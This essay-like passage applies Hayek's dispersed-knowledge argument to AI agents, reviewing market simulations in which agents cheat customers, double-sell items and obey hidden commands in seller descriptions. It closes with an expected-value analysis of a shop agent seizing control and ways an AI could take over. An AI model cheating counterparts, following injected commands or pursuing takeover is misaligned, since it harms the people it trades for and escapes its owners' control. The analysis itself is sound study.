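Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated this problem with GPT-5.1 playing four experts and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and gained 10 points if the expert solved it. A treatment that cost the expert 2 points solved only small problems, while one that cost 6 solved both. Only the experts knew which problem each customer had.

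A customer who can't diagnose its own problem can still protect itself if it can see which treatment it gets and knows what each treatment costs the expert. Suppose the cheap treatment costs an expert 2 and the expensive one costs 6. An expert who charges 3 and 7 earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie. One who charges 3 and 9 earns three times as much by recommending the expensive treatment, so the customer should go to the first expert.

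GPT-5.1's customers looked for low prices and ignored the margins. When each expert and customer met only once, the market mostly collapsed unless the experts were liable for solving the problem or were instructed to maximise everyone's total gain. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers took part, but experts without instructions to care about others kept cheating. Letting customers recognise experts they had used before made little consistent difference.

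These results come from one model, and a better model might take margins into account. Meanwhile, the shop agent could copy the liability rule by paying the repairer only if the fridge is still cold a month later. This would give him a reason to fix the fridge, but he could still charge for a compressor it didn't need.

### Contracts that reward good decisions

The agent can pay people to use what they know instead of asking them to report it. Suppose it hires a manager for a second shop, which makes $1,000 a week before her pay. If she spent one evening a week finding out what the neighbours want, the shop would make another $200, but she values that evening at $50. With a 20 per cent share of the profit, she would gain only $40, so she stays at home. With 30 per cent, she would gain $60, so she does it. The agent's share rises from $800 to $840, although it never learns what the neighbours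 told her.

The same change would be a mistake in a shop that already made $2,000 a week. The agent's share would fall from $1,600 to $1,540, because it would give up another tenth of a larger profit to get the same $200. The agent could instead charge the manager a fixed weekly fee and let her keep the rest of the profit. She would then have a stronger reason to learn, as managers who own their cafés do in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. But she would also bear the loss in every bad week, so she would insist on a lower fee.

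In a contract, the agent can only reward what it can measure. If the manager's pay depends on this quarter's profit, she can raise her pay by cancelling the fridge's maintenance, and the agent pays for the repairs next year. Basing her pay on five years of profit would remove that temptation, but much of her pay would then depend on things she can't control, such as roadworks.

### Small trials

A trial lets the agent use customers' knowledge without anyone explaining it. If the shop tries selling rye bread for two weeks and runs out every morning, the agent can order more without finding out why people want it.

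Trials take money and time, and they can mislead when what happens in one place affects another. Suppose the agent opens one of its two shops at six in the morning, and that shop's profit rises by $300 a week. If $200 of this comes from customers who used to go to the other shop, the real gain is only $100. Opening both shops early might gain almost nothing. A rival may also copy a successful trial before the agent has finished measuring it.

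### Two branches that cannot talk

The agent could also run a copy of itself in each shop. Each copy would need computing time, cameras and access to the till, and would then see local events as they happened. If the copies can't share what they see, they may struggle to coordinate, even when they have the same goals.

Suppose the north and south branches share one temporary worker. Each morning, each branch is equally likely to be busy or quiet, independently of the other, and knows only its own situation. The worker adds $100 to the day's profit at a busy branch and $20 at a quiet one. If both branches book her, she cancels both bookings.

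| Rule | Average gain per day |
|---|---|
| Both branches see everything and send her where she is most useful | $80 |
| North always books her and South never does | $60 |
| Each branch books her when it is busy | $50 |

Each branch has four possible rules, which makes 16 combinations, and without communication none of them does better than $60. The best plan therefore doesn't use what either branch sees that morning. Using that knowledge in the obvious way makes things worse, because the two branches interfere with each other when both are busy.

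Sixteen combinations are easy to check. But if what happens on one day affects the next, each branch needs a separate choice for every history it might have seen, as a single planner does when some information is hidden from it. Over a week, the two branches have about 10¹⁵³ combinations of rules.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no efficient general method exists for problems like this. (The proof dates from 2000, and a journal version followed in 2002.) The proof covers two or more agents that share a goal, see different things and plan together in advance for a fixed number of steps. Finding their best joint plan is NEXP-complete, so no method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and any method will probably take doubly exponential time in the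 worst case. If n is 10, an exponential such as 2ⁿ is about a thousand, while a double exponential such as 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits.

The proof turns a puzzle about tiling a floor into a job for two agents. Each learns the position of one square on a grid and must name a tile to put there. They avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to the same valid pattern. Neither knows which square the other has, so to be sure of success they must have agreed on a valid pattern for the whole grid. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, it takes only 20 bits to tell an agent the position of its square, but the pattern covers more than a million squares. Ten more bits per position would multiply the number of squares by 1,024.

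Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning is also hard for a single planner when some information is hidden from it, though the problem is less severe. A single planner can combine everything it has seen into one set of beliefs about the world. A branch also has to consider what the other branch may have seen and what it would do in each case. The other branch's actions depend on its rule, which should itself depend on the first branch's rule.

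Like other worst-case results, this one doesn't rule out good approximate plans, and some kinds of problem are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) covers teams whose members, between them, see the whole situation. If no member's actions affect what happens to the others or what they see, finding the best plan is NP-complete. That is much easier than the general problem, though as far as anyone knows it is still hard in the worst case. Two branches in different cities, with separate customers and stock but a shared profit target, would nearly meet these conditions.

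### What messages and identical copies change

In the worker example, one yes-or-no message removes the whole loss. Each morning, North tells South whether it is busy. If it is, North books the worker, and otherwise South does. This earns $80 a day, as much as if both branches saw everything. The message is worth $20, so the branches should send it if it costs less than that.

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves a general version. If sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, and messages can describe everything an agent sees, a team with one shared goal can't do better than having every member report everything. Planning for the team is then about as hard as planning for a single agent, and fairly easy if the reports together reveal the whole situation. But when messages do reduce the reward, the problem is in general NEXP-complete again, since the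 team must also work out which messages are worth sending.

For AI agents in the same company, sending a message takes almost no resources, but reading it takes computing time and may distract the reader. The reports also have to contain the relevant facts. A copy in the bakery can send its camera footage to headquarters, but it can't report how the dough feels if it has no way to touch the dough.

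Identical copies of an agent have an advantage in dealing with each other. If they really share a goal, they have no reason to lie, so the limit on bargaining that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved doesn't apply to them. Each can also predict what the other would do in a given situation by asking what it would do itself. But each still lacks the other's local knowledge, such as whether the other is busy this morning.

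Being identical can even be a handicap. If both copies in the example follow the same rule, the best they can do without messages is $50 a day, because the $60 plan requires them to behave differently. Giving them different roles easily fixes this. Conflicting goals are a more serious problem. If the owner tells each copy to maximise its own branch's profit, the copies become rivals, much like the agents in Vending-Bench Arena that made agreements and broke them.

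Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a fraudulent invoice that fools one will probably fool the rest. Suppose 100 forecasters each misjudge a branch's daily sales by about $10. If their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts is off by only about $1. If half the variance in their errors comes from something they all share, such as their training, the average is still off by about $7.

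Drago and Laine (2025) make a related argument about ideas in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*. People with different goals explore different parts of the world and meet different people, so together they discover more than a group of identical minds would. The essay also promotes their plan to build AI trained on individual people's knowledge, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their argument is stronger for new ideas than for observations. Copies of one agent in 200 shops would see 200 different streets, but if they all thought selling rye bread was a silly idea, none would try it.

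Agents don't necessarily need a leader to work together. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated without a central director.

### Markets of AI agents

When agents work for different people, they have to find each other, exchange information and agree on terms. In late 2025, researchers at Microsoft tested how well AI agents do this in a simulated market where each customer and each business had one (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, *Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). In one version, 100 customers wanted meals from 300 Mexican restaurants. A customer might want certain dishes, live music and outdoor seating, and got no benefit from a restaurant that lacked any of them. The customer's agent could search for restaurants, question the restaurants' agents, receive offers and pay.

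The knowledge was dispersed, since no customer's agent knew at the start which restaurants had live music or what they charged. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. With a more realistic search, the leading models did worse, but they still beat a rule that simply picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

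When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many they could see. In a separate test with three businesses, the agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. A restaurant would therefore gain more by replying quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

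Bansal and colleagues also let businesses try to manipulate the agents, for example by inventing awards or hiding commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. Weaker models, including GPT-4o, often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when it used hidden commands. These models are now old, and later ones may do better. The test was easier than a real market in one respect. Every fact the customers needed was already in some restaurant's records, so the test measured how well agents find and pass on existing knowledge but not whether they can discover anything new.

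In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then traded real belongings for a week without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, so the agents knew only a small part of what their owners knew. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he already owned that board, which he could have told it in a second.

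Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, and rated their deals as equally fair.

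In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for dishonest and careless trading over a longer period. They simulated three second-hand markets, each using a different model, and in each, 100 agents spent 30 days trading items from real eBay listings. They then copied each market, switched 20 of the agents to one of five test models, and continued for another week with ordinary instructions, sales targets with deadlines, or instructions to exploit other traders.

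Even with ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. The market made this easy because it didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. About 15 per cent of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. When the sellers were instructed to exploit people, that share averaged 33 per cent and reached 55.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly because sellers sold items they never had.

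The targets and deadlines are a simple version of a contract that rewards results. They raised the number of agreed deals from 1,457 to 1,921, but every model also tried more often to sell the same item twice. An owner who counted only deals would have thought the targets succeeded. Each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

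Simulated markets can also mislead researchers. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) examined a simulation in which a rule meant to protect buyers appeared to work very well. Much of the effect depended on the software around the models, and giving sellers a stronger incentive to make money didn't consistently raise their profits. If simulated sellers don't respond to money as real ones do, their prices are a poor guide to a real market.

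### Four settings

Whether a planner can use other people's knowledge depends on what those people risk or gain by sharing it, so the same planner would get different results in different settings.

| Setting | How local knowledge affects decisions | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian state | Officials demand reports and watch people | People hide bad news, and nobody can safely correct the leaders |
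| Freer state | Prices, newspapers, courts and elections bring out what people know | Well-organised groups can block or distort decisions |
| Multinational company | Managers report to headquarters, which checks them against outside prices and rivals | Managers adjust their reports to get bigger budgets or easier targets |
| Loose network | People act directly on what they know | Members duplicate work or leave it to others, and nobody can settle disputes |

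AI would help an authoritarian state most with watching and reading. For instance, it could compare a factory's reports with its electricity use, which would make some lies harder to tell. It can't easily record an idea that an engineer keeps to herself because she could lose her job if an experiment failed. Drago and Laine argue that AI planning of a whole society would need "a camera on every corner" and far more, and that people would resist. A state that only wants to find its opponents needs much less information than one that wants to allocate every resource well.

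A freer state hears about mistakes sooner, but can't always force people to cooperate with a plan. A multinational company can still use prices set outside it, which a state would lose if it owned every bakery. Easy communication helps loose networks in particular. For example, two hundred independent shops could use agents to offer each other surplus bread every evening, although they would still need some way to exclude shops that take bread but never offer any.

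None of this proves that the freest setting always produces the most. An authoritarian government can leave most prices and businesses alone, and a company in a free country can ignore its staff. Real institutions often combine several of these settings, as a project in Chile did in the early 1970s.

### Project Cybersyn

In 1971, Chile's elected socialist government was taking over many companies and had few experienced people to run them. It hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design Project Cybersyn, a computer system for coordinating the companies. State enterprises sent production figures to Santiago by telex, a telephone-like network for typed messages, and a computer there compared the figures with their normal range.

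Beer wanted to leave some decisions to the factories. If a figure moved outside its usual range, the system was to alert the factory's own managers first. The warning would go to a higher level only if they failed to solve the problem within a set time. Most local knowledge could therefore stay in the factories, and the centre needed only a few numbers from each one.

The network had its best-known success in October 1972, when a strike by truck owners threatened the supply of food and fuel. Officials used the telex machines to find out where goods were running short, which roads were open and which trucks were still available, then redirected those trucks. Local people knew these facts and had a reason to report them quickly.

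The messages contributed more to the success than the computer did. The success came in an emergency, when everyone on the government's side agreed on what mattered most. Without the prices that Hayek considered essential, Cybersyn had no comparable way to decide whether Chile should use its steel for fridges or for buses. The figures were often late, and managers had an incentive to make their factories look good. The designers never completed the system, and it ended with the military coup of September 1973. Cybersyn is evidence that a centre can coordinate usefully while leaving local decisions to local people, but it ran too briefly to show whether it could have replaced markets.

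### Destroying and producing

An agent might be able to wreck an economy even if it couldn't run one. It seems plausible that destruction requires less of an economy's dispersed knowledge than production does. A bakery, for example, needs an oven, flour, power, a baker and much else, and losing any one of them stops it from making bread.

Suppose there are ten such requirements. A planner with a 90 per cent chance of securing each one has only a 35 per cent chance of getting any bread. An attacker can know much less and still succeed, because trying to cut off all ten gives a 97 per cent chance of stopping production, even if each attempt has only a 30 per cent chance of working.

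The advantage shrinks when there are substitutes. If a town has 20 bakeries with separate supplies, the same attacker has about a 56 per cent chance of stopping all of them, and less if people make repairs, borrow flour or bake at home. In 1943, American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt because planners believed that German industry couldn't do without them. Germany used its stocks, imported bearings and redesigned machines to need fewer, and its weapons production kept rising into 1944. Local people protected the system because they knew about substitutes that the attackers didn't.

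The claim therefore holds for breaking a particular thing and for weapons that destroy everything over a wide area. It is weaker for disabling a flexible economy, and it fails for precise destruction, because targeting one person in a city without harming the neighbours takes a great deal of local knowledge.

An agent could instead take control by force. Drago and Laine note that someone could take over the world without being able to run it well, just as many governments hold territory while badly mismanaging it. Hayek's argument therefore doesn't rule out a takeover. It does suggest that the agent may gain less than it hoped, because threats can make a baker come to work but give her no reason to mention that the flour is going off.

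In the earlier example based on Carlsmith's comparison, the shop agent had a 90 per cent chance of successfully seizing the business, which made the attempt worth 81 to it, compared with 60 for its ordinary work. If losing the staff's cooperation cut the value of control from 100 to 70, the attempt would be worth only 54, and the agent would do better to keep working for the owner.

This loss would not deter some agents. One that mainly wanted to keep a reward number high would need electricity and replacement parts but not a thriving economy. One that cared about the next hundred years might accept ten poor years while it trained machines to do people's work. An agent could also avoid most of the loss by seizing only the power to tax and command. It could leave the bakers, shops and prices as they were and take a share of the output, as many conquerors have done.
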